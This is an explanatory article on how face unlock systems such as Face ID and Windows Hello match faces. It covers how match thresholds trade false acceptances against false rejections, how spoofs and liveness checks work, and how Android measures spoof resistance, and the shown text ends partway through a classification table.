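# Performance and security trade-offs in face unlock and similar machine-learning systems

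## How face unlock works and which of its settings can be changed

Face unlock lets people unlock a phone, tablet or computer by showing its camera their face instead of typing a passcode. Apple calls the feature Face ID and Microsoft calls it Windows Hello; Google and Samsung build their own versions into Pixel and Galaxy phones. All of them depend on machine learning. Usually, a neural network trained on a very large number of faces turns each new picture into a list of numbers, which the device compares with the lists it computed when the owner first set up the feature.

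Many people unlock their devices more than a hundred times a day, according to Apple's *Biometric security*, so using a glance instead of a passcode saves a good deal of typing. But face unlock may refuse the device's owner or open the device for somebody else. With a given camera and network, a setting that makes one of these errors rarer usually makes the other more common. The manufacturer, which builds the device and trains its models, fixes most of that balance before the device goes on sale. Owners can change a few settings afterwards, as can operators, the organisations that deploy face authentication, such as a bank with an app or an employer with managed laptops.

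### Enrolment

An iPhone owner must set a passcode before setting up Face ID, and the passcode remains the fallback whenever face unlock fails or the phone does not allow it. The owner then moves their head gently in a circle so that the camera sees the face from every angle. The phone computes several lists of numbers from these images and discards the images. The lists form the template, which the phone compares with every later face. Face ID can also add to the template after some unlocks. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the template is encrypted so that only the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the processor, can use it, and the phone does not send it to Apple or include it in backups.

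### One unlock attempt

An unlock attempt begins when the owner raises the phone or taps the screen. The front camera system searches for a face, and when it finds one, Apple's Face ID runs the attention check, which tests whether the eyes are open and directed at the device. The phone then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and uses the way they land to build a depth map, a record of how far each part of the face is from the camera. It also takes a flat infrared picture. The camera shuffles the order of these captures and projects a pattern specific to the device, which makes it harder for an attacker to feed in a recording. It digitally signs the captures and sends them to the Secure Enclave.

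Face recognition software normally prepares the picture before comparing faces. Windows Hello locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and checks that the head is turned no more than 15 degrees away from the device (Microsoft, *Windows Hello face authentication*). Similarly, *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a research test suite for attacks on face recognition, aligns each face, crops away the rest of the picture and resizes the result to 112 by 112 pixels.

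The cropped face goes to the matcher, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the distance between embeddings useful for comparing faces, though the individual numbers have no plain meaning such as "width of nose". Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained *FaceNet*, an early and influential system from Google, on groups of three pictures, two of one person and one of somebody else. They adjusted the network until the embeddings of the two pictures of the same person were closer to each other than to the third, by a fixed margin. After training on 100 to 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people, the network could represent a face it had never seen with only 128 numbers.

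### The distance rule

The device now has an embedding of the new face and a template of the owner's. Yang and colleagues write the decision in the form that much of the research literature uses:

accept if ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² < δ

In this formula, x₁ is a picture from enrolment, x₂ is the new picture, and f is the matcher, so f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the two embeddings. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between the embeddings, which is calculated by subtracting one from the other entry by entry, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. The symbol δ (delta) is the match threshold, the distance below which two faces count as the same person. Matchers of this kind scale every embedding to length 1, so the squared distance ranges from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4, for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

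Embeddings with three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the template holds one embedding, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the owner looks at the phone in good light, giving (0.8, 0.6, 0). The differences are −0.2, 0.2 and 0, and their squares are 0.04, 0.04 and 0, which add up to a squared distance of 0.08. The table adds three more invented faces and shows the results at two thresholds.

| New capture | Embedding | Squared distance | Result if δ = 1.1 | Result if δ = 0.7 |
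|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, good light | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.08 | accept | accept |
| Owner, scarf and poor light | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.04 | accept | refuse |
| Stranger who resembles the owner | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.72 | accept | refuse |
| Stranger who does not | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.28 | refuse | refuse |

No threshold δ admits the owner in the scarf and rejects the lookalike, because the lookalike lies nearer to the template than the owner does. Changing δ only changes which mistakes the phone makes. Avoiding both mistakes requires a better matcher, a better camera or a template that already includes the scarf.

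Two error rates describe the system's performance over many faces. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is how often the system accepts a randomly chosen other person. Schroff and colleagues compute it as the share of test pairs of different people whose distance is no greater than the threshold δ. The false rejection rate (FRR) is how often the system refuses the enrolled person, which the Android Developers Blog (2018) describes as how often a legitimate owner has to try again. Raising δ increases FAR and lowers FRR.

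A threshold applies only to the matcher it was set for. Yang and colleagues calculated the best δ for 15 face recognition models on the same photographs and got values from 1.083 to 1.683, so a manufacturer that replaces the matcher has to set a new threshold. The direction of the scale also varies. Microsoft describes a threshold that rises when several people enrol on one computer, which makes matching stricter. On the distance scale, stricter matching means a smaller δ.

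### The liveness check and the fallback

A sharp photograph of the owner can easily pass the distance rule, because it shows the owner's features and the matcher is trained to ignore differences in lighting and angle. Face unlock systems therefore need a liveness check, which is meant to distinguish a living face from a copy. Face ID does this with a second neural network, trained to detect photos and masks, that runs alongside the matching network. The depth map also helps, because a print is flat. Windows Hello relies partly on its infrared camera, since a face in an ordinary photograph or on an LCD screen does not show up properly in infrared.

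The phone opens if the face passes both the match and the liveness check. If it fails either, the owner can try again, but after five failed attempts an iPhone requires the passcode. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* lists other times when the passcode is required, including after a restart and after 48 hours without an unlock. Samsung's limits are tighter. According to its *How to Use Face Recognition on a Galaxy Phone*, a Galaxy phone can require the PIN, pattern or password at least once every 24 hours and after four hours without use.

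### Three ways in for a stranger

The simplest way for the wrong person to unlock a phone is by chance resemblance, as when someone finds a lost phone and their face is close enough to the stored template. The false accept rate (FAR) measures this risk for strangers drawn at random, and Apple puts it below one in a million for Face ID with one enrolled appearance. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* warns that the probability is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed, and recommends that anyone concerned about this use a passcode. The risk depends on the match threshold, the number of enrolled appearances and the number of tries allowed before the phone requires a passcode.

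A spoof is a copy of the owner's face, such as a photo, video or mask, that an attacker shows to the camera. Because the attacker has picked a victim and prepared for the attack, the rate at which random strangers unlock the device gives almost no guidance about this risk. Google introduced a separate measure for Android, the spoof acceptance rate (SAR), which is the share of spoof attempts that unlock the device. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* counts a spoof as valid only if it would pass the matcher with the liveness check switched off. A good copy may match the template as closely as the owner's face does, so a tighter threshold is a poor defence, and protection has to come from the camera and the liveness check.

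An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gives the wrong answer. In an impersonation attack, which makes the system accept one person as another, the attacker starts from a picture x of their own face and has a computer search for a slightly altered picture x′ that solves this problem:

make ‖f(x′) − f(xʳ)‖² as small as possible, while x′ stays within a distance ε of x

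The picture xʳ shows the victim, and ε (epsilon) limits the size of the alteration. To a person, x′ still looks like the attacker, but its embedding is now close to the victim's. Attackers can also put the alteration on an object they carry or wear, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that used specially patterned eyeglasses. The altered face is neither a natural lookalike nor a copy of the owner's, so a system can have excellent FAR and SAR and still be fooled by it. Android's test covers copies of the face but, as Google acknowledges, not attacks with LEDs or special patterns. When Google wrote the guidance, nobody had shown that such attacks worked against depth-based systems, though Google saw no reason in principle why they could not. The setting that most directly affects this attack is how the matcher is trained, which only the manufacturer can change.

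### The attention check

Someone can also try to unlock the phone by holding it up to the owner's face while the owner sleeps. The face matches and is live, so it passes both the distance rule and the liveness check. The attention check is meant to prevent this.

Google's Pixel 4 launched with no option to require open eyes for face unlock, and Google's support page warned owners to keep the phone somewhere safe, such as a front pocket (MacRumors, 2019, *Google Pixel 4's Face Unlock Feature Works With Eyes Closed*). Google added the option with the April 2020 security update (Thurrott, *Google Updates Pixel 4 to Require Open Eyes for Face Unlock*). Current Pixels have a "Require attention on screen" switch, and Galaxy phones have "Require Open Eyes".

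On an iPhone, the attention check is on by default, and the owner can turn it off. A blind owner may be unable to direct their eyes at the screen, so the iPhone turns the check off automatically if the owner activates VoiceOver, its screen reader, during setup. Glasses can also interfere with the check. In a single anecdotal report on Apple's support forum, *Face ID issue warning on my iPhone after iOS 26 update* (2025), an owner wrote that Face ID worked again once the attention requirement was off, and suspected their light-reactive lenses were the cause. But according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, "Requiring attention makes Face ID more secure."

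The check does little to protect an owner who is awake and glances at a phone someone else is holding. Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* warns that looking at the device can unlock it even when the owner does not intend to. Apple and Google both let the owner suspend face unlock in advance. On an iPhone, the owner holds the side button and a volume button for two seconds and then locks the phone, which can then be opened only with the passcode.

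### Who controls what

Apple, Google and Samsung do not offer owners a setting for the match threshold. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, owners can enrol an alternate appearance, allow unlocking with a mask, choose whether a face also authorises payments and fills in passwords, and delete their face data. Adding a second appearance is the closest option to loosening the threshold, because a stranger's face could then match either one. Apple puts the chance of a false match at up to 1 in 500,000 with two appearances, instead of 1 in 1,000,000 with one.

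Samsung's Galaxy S10+ had a "Faster Recognition" switch, with a description saying that it "improves speed but reduces security". NDTV unlocked a review unit with a selfie and with a video while the switch was on, but neither worked once it was off. Samsung's current list of face settings no longer includes the switch. Owners also cannot add hardware that the device lacks. Apple's new face unlock for the iPhone Duo uses an ordinary front camera and is not Face ID, according to reports collected in *iOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026).

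Most of the settings available to operators only restrict how face unlock is used. Employers can stop users of supervised iPhones from adding or removing enrolled faces, and management software such as BlackBerry's *iOS and iPadOS* rules can block unlocking with Face ID. Citrix offers a similar setting for the work profile, the separate area for company apps on an Android phone. Android app developers can also set the minimum strength of biometric their apps accept, according to Android's *Biometrics*. An operator that buys face comparison as an online service has more freedom because it can choose its own cut-off for the scores. Yang and colleagues computed their own cut-offs for Microsoft's and Tencent's services, and a bank could do the same.

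| Setting | Who controls it | What it trades |
|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | Manufacturer, or an operator that runs its own face comparison | A stricter threshold refuses the owner more often; a looser one admits more lookalikes |
| Camera and liveness check | Manufacturer | Better protection against spoofs can cost speed, hardware and some refusals of living faces |
| Robust training of the matcher | Manufacturer | Resistance to adversarial examples costs accuracy on ordinary faces and more computing |
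| Template updates | Manufacturer; the owner can delete the template and enrol again | Updates keep pace with a changing face but may bring another person's face into the template |
| Retraining of the models | Manufacturer | New models can fix weaknesses but may change who gets in and who does not |
| Tries and time limits before the passcode | Manufacturer | Tighter limits mean more typing; looser ones give an attacker more chances |
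| Attention check | Owner | Turning it off helps some owners with glasses or low vision, and lets others use a sleeping owner's face |
| Second appearance | Owner, unless an operator blocks changes | Fewer refusals when the owner's look varies, for up to twice the chance of a false match |
| Unlocking with a mask | Owner | Works with the mouth and nose covered, but relies on the area around the eyes and is less accurate |
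| What a face may open | Owner, operator and manufacturer | Each added use saves typing and gives an intruder more to reach |
| Face unlock on or off | Owner; an operator can forbid it | Turning it off closes every route through the camera and brings back the passcode at each unlock |

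## Setting the match threshold

To choose a match threshold, a manufacturer has to know what distances its matcher produces for pictures of the same person and for pictures of different people. Testers run many pairs of pictures through the matcher and record the squared distance for each pair. On a chart of the results, the same-person pairs form a hump at small distances and the different-person pairs form another at large ones. The humps overlap because some pictures of the same person, like those of the owner with and without the scarf in the earlier example, are at least as far apart as some pictures of different people, like those of the owner and the lookalike.

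Suppose, for illustration, that both humps are bell curves (normal distributions) with a standard deviation of 0.2, one centred on 0.6 for same-person pairs and the other on 1.6 for different-person pairs. FRR is then the part of the same-person hump above the threshold δ, and FAR is the part of the different-person hump below it:

FRR(δ) = 1 − Φ((δ − 0.6) / 0.2)

FAR(δ) = Φ((δ − 1.6) / 0.2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve to the left of the point z standard deviations above its centre.

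| Threshold δ | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.13% | 2.3% (1 in 44) |
| 1.1 | 0.62% | 0.62% (1 in 161) |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 0.13% (1 in 741) |
| 0.9 | 6.7% | 0.023% (1 in 4,300) |
| 0.8 | 15.9% | 0.0032% (1 in 31,600) |

Each step toward a tighter threshold raises the owner's false rejection rate (FRR) by more than the last. Lowering the threshold from 1.2 to 1.1 adds half a percentage point, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 adds more than nine.

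Plotting FRR against FAR for every value of δ gives the detection error trade-off curve. Testers usually put FAR on a logarithmic scale. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) point out in *Beyond ROC-AUC* that on an ordinary scale, FARs between 1 in 1,000 and 1 would fill 99.9% of the axis, and few systems operate in that range. The same problem affects a popular summary score that averages a matcher's performance over all FARs from 0 to 1. Ahmed and Imtiaz tested FaceNet and a newer matcher, ArcFace, on the same pairs of faces. FaceNet had the better average, but ArcFace accepted more genuine pairs at a FAR of 1 in 1,000, so a manufacturer that relied on the average would have picked the worse matcher for a phone.

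A better matcher rejects fewer genuine pairs at any given rate of false matches. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) gave the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. For one, a threshold loose enough to accept the pair would also have accepted 48% of pairs of strangers. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched the photographs with scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers reach.

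### What a current matcher achieves

Koutsianos, Mošner and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, trained a matcher on 42 million pictures of 2 million people and trained an ArcFace matcher the same way for comparison. They tested both on IJB-B and IJB-C, two standard collections of faces photographed in uncontrolled conditions. The table gives the true acceptance rate, which is the share of same-person pairs accepted, with FRR (100% minus that share) in brackets.

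| Test set and matcher | At a FAR of 1 in 10,000 | At a FAR of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IJB-C, new matcher | 97.78% (2.22%) | 96.35% (3.65%) |
| IJB-C, ArcFace | 97.54% (2.46%) | 95.70% (4.30%) |
| IJB-B, new matcher | 96.44% (3.56%) | 93.67% (6.33%) |
| IJB-B, ArcFace | 96.09% (3.91%) | 92.26% (7.74%) |

With the new matcher, cutting the FAR to a tenth multiplied refusals by about 1.6 on IJB-C and 1.8 on IJB-B. The improved training helped most at the stricter setting. Koutsianos and colleagues trained most versions only once, but when they trained a closely related version three times, its scores barely varied between runs.

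Picture quality makes a larger difference than either change. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a NIST report by Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), lists five leading algorithms that refused 0.21% to 0.22% of genuine pairs at a FAR of 1 in 10,000. Those pairs were police mugshots, which are well lit and face the camera. A phone owner also faces the camera, but often in poor light or at an odd angle, so the FRR of a phone with a comparable matcher probably lies between the two sets of results. A phone's FRR also includes attempts in which the camera captures no usable face, which tests of the matcher alone leave out.

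Very low FARs are hard to measure. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, notes that a widely used test set, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has only 3,000 different-person pairs. At a FAR of 1 in 10,000, those pairs would produce an average of 0.3 false matches, so finding none is only weak evidence that a system meets that rate. Ahmed and Imtiaz built 2 million different-person pairs from the same photographs, but even these would produce only about two false matches at a FAR of 1 in a million.

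### The threshold that costs least

Grother describes the threshold as a way for whoever runs a system to carry out a policy. One reasonable policy is to choose the δ with the lowest expected cost over a year:

C(δ) = N₁ × FRR(δ) × c₁ + N₂ × FAR(δ) × c₂

N₁ is the number of genuine attempts, and c₁ is the harm from one refusal. N₂ is the number of impostor attempts, and c₂ is the harm from one break-in.

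Lowering δ slightly refuses a few more genuine attempts and stops a few more impostors. Let g(δ) and h(δ) be the heights of the same-person and different-person humps at δ. A small reduction in δ then adds refusals in proportion to N₁ × g(δ) × c₁ and removes break-ins in proportion to N₂ × h(δ) × c₂. The cost is lowest where the two effects cancel out:

g(δ) / h(δ) = (N₂ × c₂) / (N₁ × c₁)

Call the right-hand side K. It measures how heavily false acceptances weigh against false rejections. For the two bell curves above, solving the equation gives

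δ* = 1.1 − 0.04 × ln K

where ln is the natural logarithm. When K is 1, the best threshold is 1.1, where FAR and FRR are equal. A larger K calls for a smaller δ.

The table gives the expected combined yearly cost of refusals and break-ins for two hypothetical devices. The first is a shared tablet that a family unlocks 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and each refusal wastes one cent's worth of time. Visitors and others who should not use it try 50 times a year, and each success costs the family $2, perhaps for a game somebody buys. The second device is a phone with a banking app. Its owner also unlocks it 7,300 times a year at one cent per refusal, but a stranger tries it only once a year, and a break-in would cost $5,000.

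| Threshold δ | Family tablet | Banking phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $2.37 | $113.85 |
| 1.1 | $1.07 | $31.50 |
| 1.0 | $1.80 | $8.41 |
| 0.9 | $4.90 | $6.04 |
| 0.8 | $11.59 | $11.74 |

For the tablet, K is 100 / 73, or about 1.4, and the best threshold is 1.09. At that threshold, the tablet refuses the family 0.7% of the time and admits about 1 stranger in 190. For the phone, K is 5,000 / 73, or about 68, and the best threshold is 0.93. The phone then refuses its owner 4.9% of the time and admits about 1 stranger in 2,400. Tightening the phone's threshold further, to 0.8, would cause more harm through refusals than it would prevent from break-ins.

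The best threshold δ depends on guesses about impostors and losses. If a phone break-in cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, the best δ would fall by only 0.09, but the false rejection rate (FRR) would rise from 4.9% to 11.6%.

Researchers in speaker recognition use the same formula to compare systems. In the version Ahmed and Imtiaz apply, 99 of every 100 attempts come from impostors and both kinds of error carry equal weight, so K is 99. The banking phone has a similar K because, although impostor attempts are rare, a successful one is very expensive.

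An operator that runs its own face comparison could set its threshold this way, but a manufacturer chooses one threshold for all its customers. Apple publishes the same Face ID match probability for the iPad and the iPhone.

### Repeated tries and extra enrolments

Apple publishes match probabilities for Face ID and for Touch ID, its fingerprint reader. The Face ID figure also applies when the owner allows unlocking with a mask. The last column of the table multiplies each probability by the five tries the device allows.

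| What the owner has enrolled | Apple's figure | Upper limit for five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Face ID, one appearance | below 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Face ID, two appearances | up to 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touch ID, one finger | below 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Touch ID, five fingers | up to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Extra enrolments and repeated tries both raise the risk of a false match. In both cases, the chance of at least one false match is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If a stranger has a chance p of matching one template, the chance of matching at least one of two is at most 2p, and the chance of succeeding at least once in five tries is at most 5p. Apple's figures for two appearances and five fingers are exactly two and five times its figures for one appearance and one finger.

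Giving a single stranger five tries instead of one probably raises the risk of a false match by much less than a factor of five, because someone whose face is far from the template on the first try will almost certainly be far from it on the fifth. The risk approaches five times that of a single try only if five different strangers try once each. With one appearance enrolled, the upper limit for five tries is 1 in 200,000, which equals the chance of guessing a randomly chosen six-digit passcode in five tries.

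Apple gives no false rejection rate (FRR) with these probabilities, although owners notice refusals far more often than break-ins. At an FRR of 10%, an owner who unlocks a phone 100 times a day would be refused 10 times a day, or 3,650 times a year. At 2%, it would be twice a day, or 730 times a year. Trying again may not help much, because whatever caused the first refusal, such as a scarf or bright sun, is usually still there.

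On the invented curve, cutting FRR from 10% to 2% requires raising δ from 0.86 to 1.01, which increases FAR from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 620. The owner gets eight fewer refusals a day. The added risk arises only if a stranger gets hold of the phone. The stranger's chance of unlocking it within five tries is then at most 1 in 124, up from 1 in 2,000. Many owners might reasonably accept that trade-off for a phone with little of value on it. For the banking phone, the cost formula gives a δ between the two.

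### People who match more often than the average

All these calculations use an average FAR for random strangers, but the people most likely to pick up a phone are often relatives. Hanaoka and colleagues tested face recognition algorithms on 5,938 pictures of 698 pairs of twins, many of them photographed at Twins Days festivals in the United States. They set each threshold to give a FAR of 1 in 10,000 on mugshots of unrelated people of the same sex. The five leading algorithms then falsely matched the following shares of the festival twins:

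| Pair | Share falsely matched |
|---|---|
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3% to 16% |

A stricter threshold is not a practical way to tell identical twins apart. The distances between their pictures overlap so much with those between two pictures of one person that, according to Hanaoka and colleagues, a threshold that separated twins would reject genuine users too often to be usable. A few algorithms did reject most identical twins, but they also failed to match pictures of the same person. The more accurate algorithms did no better on same-sex twins. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that skin texture might distinguish twins, but many matchers shrink the picture first, which removes that detail.

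The NIST algorithms were prototypes that used ordinary flat photographs, so these percentages do not apply to Face ID, which also records depth. Apple's warning about twins, siblings and young children does cover Face ID, and Apple adds that unlocking with a mask raises the risk further. Twins are not especially rare. According to Grother, 0.7% of people in the United States are an identical twin and 2.4% are a fraternal twin. The average FAR is also a poor guide to the risk on a family tablet, because the person trying to unlock it may be the owner's younger brother.

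Some pairs of unrelated people also match more often than others. Grother reported results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal FAR of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the false match rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, about 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana, and only about 1 in a million for one born in each country. An average over people from all over the world therefore includes many pairs that are easy to tell apart, while a thief in Accra is likely to come from the same population as the phone's owner.

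False acceptance rates often differ much more between demographic groups than refusal rates do. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, an overview from a US think tank, reports that false matches are often more than 100 times as common in the worst-served group as in the best-served one. Yet many algorithms accept 98% to 99% of genuine pairs in every group when the threshold limits FAR to 0.03%. People in a badly served group may therefore find that face unlock reliably accepts them, and have no way of noticing that it also accepts more strangers. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists both error rates by age, sex and race for the algorithms NIST tests, so an operator can check them before buying.

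Some people, whatever group they belong to, resemble an unusually large number of others. Biometrics researchers call them wolves. A tester can form 499,500 different-person pairs from 1,000 people, but each person appears in 999 of those pairs, so the threshold can change noticeably depending on whether the sample includes a single wolf. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, measured the effect on pictures of products, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks. Setting the threshold in the usual way, from all the pairs, produced up to 2.87 times the intended FAR. Khazem's alternative also compares the two new pictures with everyone in the test sample, and accepts them only if they resemble each other more than nearly all the other pairs do. This kept FAR at the intended level, but Khazem did not test faces, and the guarantee covers unrelated people, not lookalikes.

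Grother showed that at a fixed threshold, very small pictures and faces turned to the side produce more false matches as well as more refusals. If a manufacturer sets the threshold using sharp frontal pictures, it will therefore be too loose for blurry or sideways ones. This is a good reason for checks such as Microsoft's limit on how far the head may turn.

### Why a low FAR does not measure resistance to attack

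FAR covers only people who show their own faces to the camera. An attacker could instead bypass the camera and send the system random numbers. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) studied this case in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*.

In a toy example, a system describes each person by one number between 0 and 1. All the owner's samples fall below 0.5 and everybody else's fall above it, so the system learns to accept anything below 0.5. On real people, its false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) are both zero. But an attacker who knows nothing about the owner can submit random numbers between 0 and 1. Each has a 50% chance of falling below 0.5, so the attacker will get in after two tries on average.

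Real systems use hundreds of numbers per sample, and one person's samples fill a tiny part of the possible space. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the region a system accepts is equally small. They built 16 systems by combining four biometrics (face, voice, walking style and touchscreen swipes) with four kinds of classifier (models that learn a boundary between the owner's samples and other people's). For faces, they used FaceNet embeddings from 100 people, with 512 numbers in each embedding. They trained a separate classifier for each person, sent it a million random embeddings and repeated the experiment 50 times. In 9 of the 16 systems, the average share of random inputs accepted was higher than the ordinary error rate.

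The table gives the results for faces. FAR is measured at the threshold where it roughly equals FRR, and the last two columns show the effect of the remedy Zhao and colleagues propose.

| Classifier | FAR | Random inputs accepted | FAR after remedy | Random inputs accepted after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (flat boundary) | 5% | 15% | 6.5% | 11% |
| Radial support vector machine (curved boundary) | 4% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
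| Random forest (vote of many decision trees) | 3% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 6.5% | 4% |

An attacker would need fewer than two tries on average against the random forest, even though the system wrongly accepted only 3% of other people's faces. The cause is the same as in the toy example. Training penalises a classifier for putting a real person on the wrong side of the boundary. Most of the space contains no people, so the classifier can put it on the owner's side without penalty.

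The remedy is to fill some of the empty space during training. Zhao and colleagues generated random embeddings, using a distribution that depends on the owner's average values, and labelled them as "not the owner". This removed the random forest's weakness without raising FAR. Their table shows that the share of random inputs accepted fell below FAR in all but two systems, although their text says it did so in every system. Both exceptions used the linear support vector machine, which still accepted 11% of random inputs for faces, against a FAR of 6.5%, and 6% for voices, against 3%.

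Attackers who cannot submit embeddings directly may still be able to submit pictures. When Zhao and colleagues ran images of random pixels through FaceNet, the linear support vector machine accepted 12% of them. The first remedy, adding noise, did not help because the embeddings of such images occupy a tiny region that the noise almost never reaches. Adding embeddings of random images to the training data reduced acceptance to 3% or less for all four face classifiers, but raised the linear support vector machine's false acceptance rate (FAR) from 5% to 7.5%.

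The distance rule used in much face recognition research is far less exposed to this attack, because most of the empty space is too far from the template to be accepted. In a test on artificial data, Zhao and colleagues found that a distance-based matcher accepted almost no random inputs, though it made more ordinary errors than the classifiers did. An attacker would also have to get past the camera, and Apple makes that harder by having the camera sign its captures. The risk is greater for an operator that trains a separate classifier for each customer and accepts embeddings or pictures over the internet. Such an operator would have to test with random inputs as well as other people's faces.

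## Liveness checks and the camera that feeds them

A liveness check works only if a living face has some property that the copy lacks and the camera can measure. Printed photos are flat, paper and screens look different from skin in infrared light, and a recording cannot react to what the phone does next. No single difference exposes every copy.

### What a copy gets wrong

Face ID turns its infrared dots, 30,000 of them according to AppleInsider, into a depth map with a technique called structured light. The infrared camera sits a short distance from the projector, so it sees a dot on a near surface further to one side than the same dot would be on a far one. The sideways shift is

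s = f × b / z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the projector and the camera, and z is the distance to the surface. Suppose, for illustration, that f is 600 pixels and b is 25 mm. A dot on the tip of a nose 300 mm away then shifts by 50 pixels, and a dot on a cheek 330 mm away by 45.5. On a photo held up at 300 mm, both dots shift by 50. Tilting the photo does not hide its flatness, because the shifts across a flat surface change at a constant rate, while those across a face rise and fall. The signal weakens with distance: if the nose is 600 mm away, nose and cheek differ by only 1.2 pixels instead of 4.5.

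A mask of the right shape can pass a depth test, so Face ID relies on a second neural network to catch it. Depth sensing needs parts that an ordinary selfie camera lacks, including a dot projector, an infrared camera and a lamp that floods the face with infrared light. These parts take up room beside the screen and add to the price. Olma (2026) judges in *„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID* that Face ID was too expensive for HomeView, an Apple device for the home.

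An infrared camera is useful even without projected dots. It helps in low light, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple Explains How Face ID's Security Features Set It Apart*, and it lets the system detect ordinary photos, as in Windows Hello. It protects less well against someone who can photograph the owner in infrared and reproduce the image in suitable materials, though that takes more preparation than printing a selfie.

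Most Android phones have only an ordinary front camera, so their software has to look for signs of life in a flat colour picture. It can check for texture, such as the grain of paper, the pixel grid of a screen or the edge of a print, and for motion, such as blinking. These checks need no extra parts, but an attacker can fake or hide many of the signs. Android has its testers cut eye holes in a printed face and blink through them, bend the paper at the cheeks to mimic depth, and try smudging the lens. A video of the owner can also show blinking. Software can still do well with an ordinary camera. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, an article for the British consumer group Which?, that Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 meet Android's strictest standard without a depth camera.

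Unpredictable captures help against recordings, because the attacker has to make the recording before the attempt. Face ID shuffles the order of its depth and flat images for this reason. A system with an ordinary camera can flash coloured light onto the face in a random order or ask the person to say a phrase they have not seen before. Both examples come from the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules of an industry group that certifies login technology. These challenges take time, and speaking a phrase is awkward for something people do many times a day. They are also less effective against a mask, because it reflects the coloured light in real time and the wearer can still speak.

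### Refusing living faces

A liveness model usually gives each capture a score, and the manufacturer chooses the cut-off. A stricter cut-off stops more spoofs and refuses more living faces. The owner experiences those refusals in the same way as a failed match. If the matcher refuses a share m of the owner's attempts and the liveness check independently refuses a share l, the total is

FRR = 1 − (1 − m) × (1 − l)

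When m is 2%, a liveness check that refuses 1% of living faces raises FRR to 3.0%, and one that refuses 3% raises it to 4.9%. For somebody who unlocks a phone 100 times a day, the first check adds about one refusal a day and the second adds about three.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used both of those percentages to test liveness checks for remote identity verification, where people prove who they are by sending a selfie. In one round, 661 volunteers took selfies on phones that the software makers had chosen, and DHS set a 1% target for refusals, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one system caught every spoof and stayed within a 3% limit on refusals on both Android phones in the test. That system was passive, meaning that users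 only had to take a selfie.

Buyers cannot assume that other products do as well. A later DHS test of 12 passive systems and 6 active ones, which require the user to do something, found that their effectiveness varied widely (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). The best at catching spoofs, an active system from Identy.io, missed none, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Remote verification also has an advantage over face unlock, because a customer opening a bank account will tolerate a few seconds' wait, while phone owners expect the screen to open at once. Samsung's old "Faster Recognition" switch let phone owners give up some security for speed.

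### How Android measures spoof resistance

Testers begin Android's spoof test by finding the position in which a copy of a face unlocks the phone most reliably. They enrol a face in bright light and prepare copies of it: printed photos, photos and videos on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. They hold a copy 20 to 80 cm from the phone, then move it up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees, noting where it unlocks the phone. They use the most reliable position for the real test. The angle matters because, according to Android, face models are typically more permissive when the face is at a steep angle to the camera.

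The testers then repeat the attack from that position on at least 10 enrolled faces, with at least 10 attempts on each. The spoof acceptance rate is

SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / (n × U) × 100%

where n is the number of faces, U is the number of attempts per face, and S₁ to Sₙ are the numbers of successful unlocks for each face. In the smallest permitted test, with 100 attempts, seven unlocks give a SAR of 7%.

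Android uses the result to put each face unlock system in one of three classes, which determine, among other things, whether apps can rely on it. In the table, Level A spoofs, such as simple prints, are quick and cheap to make, while Level B spoofs take more skill or money.

| Class | Overall SAR | Level A spoofs | Level B spoofs | Any one type of spoof | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
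| 3 (strictest) | 0–7% | up to 7% | up to 20% | up to 40% | 1 in 50,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 7–20% | up to 20% | up to 30% | up to 40% | 1 in 50,000 | 10% |
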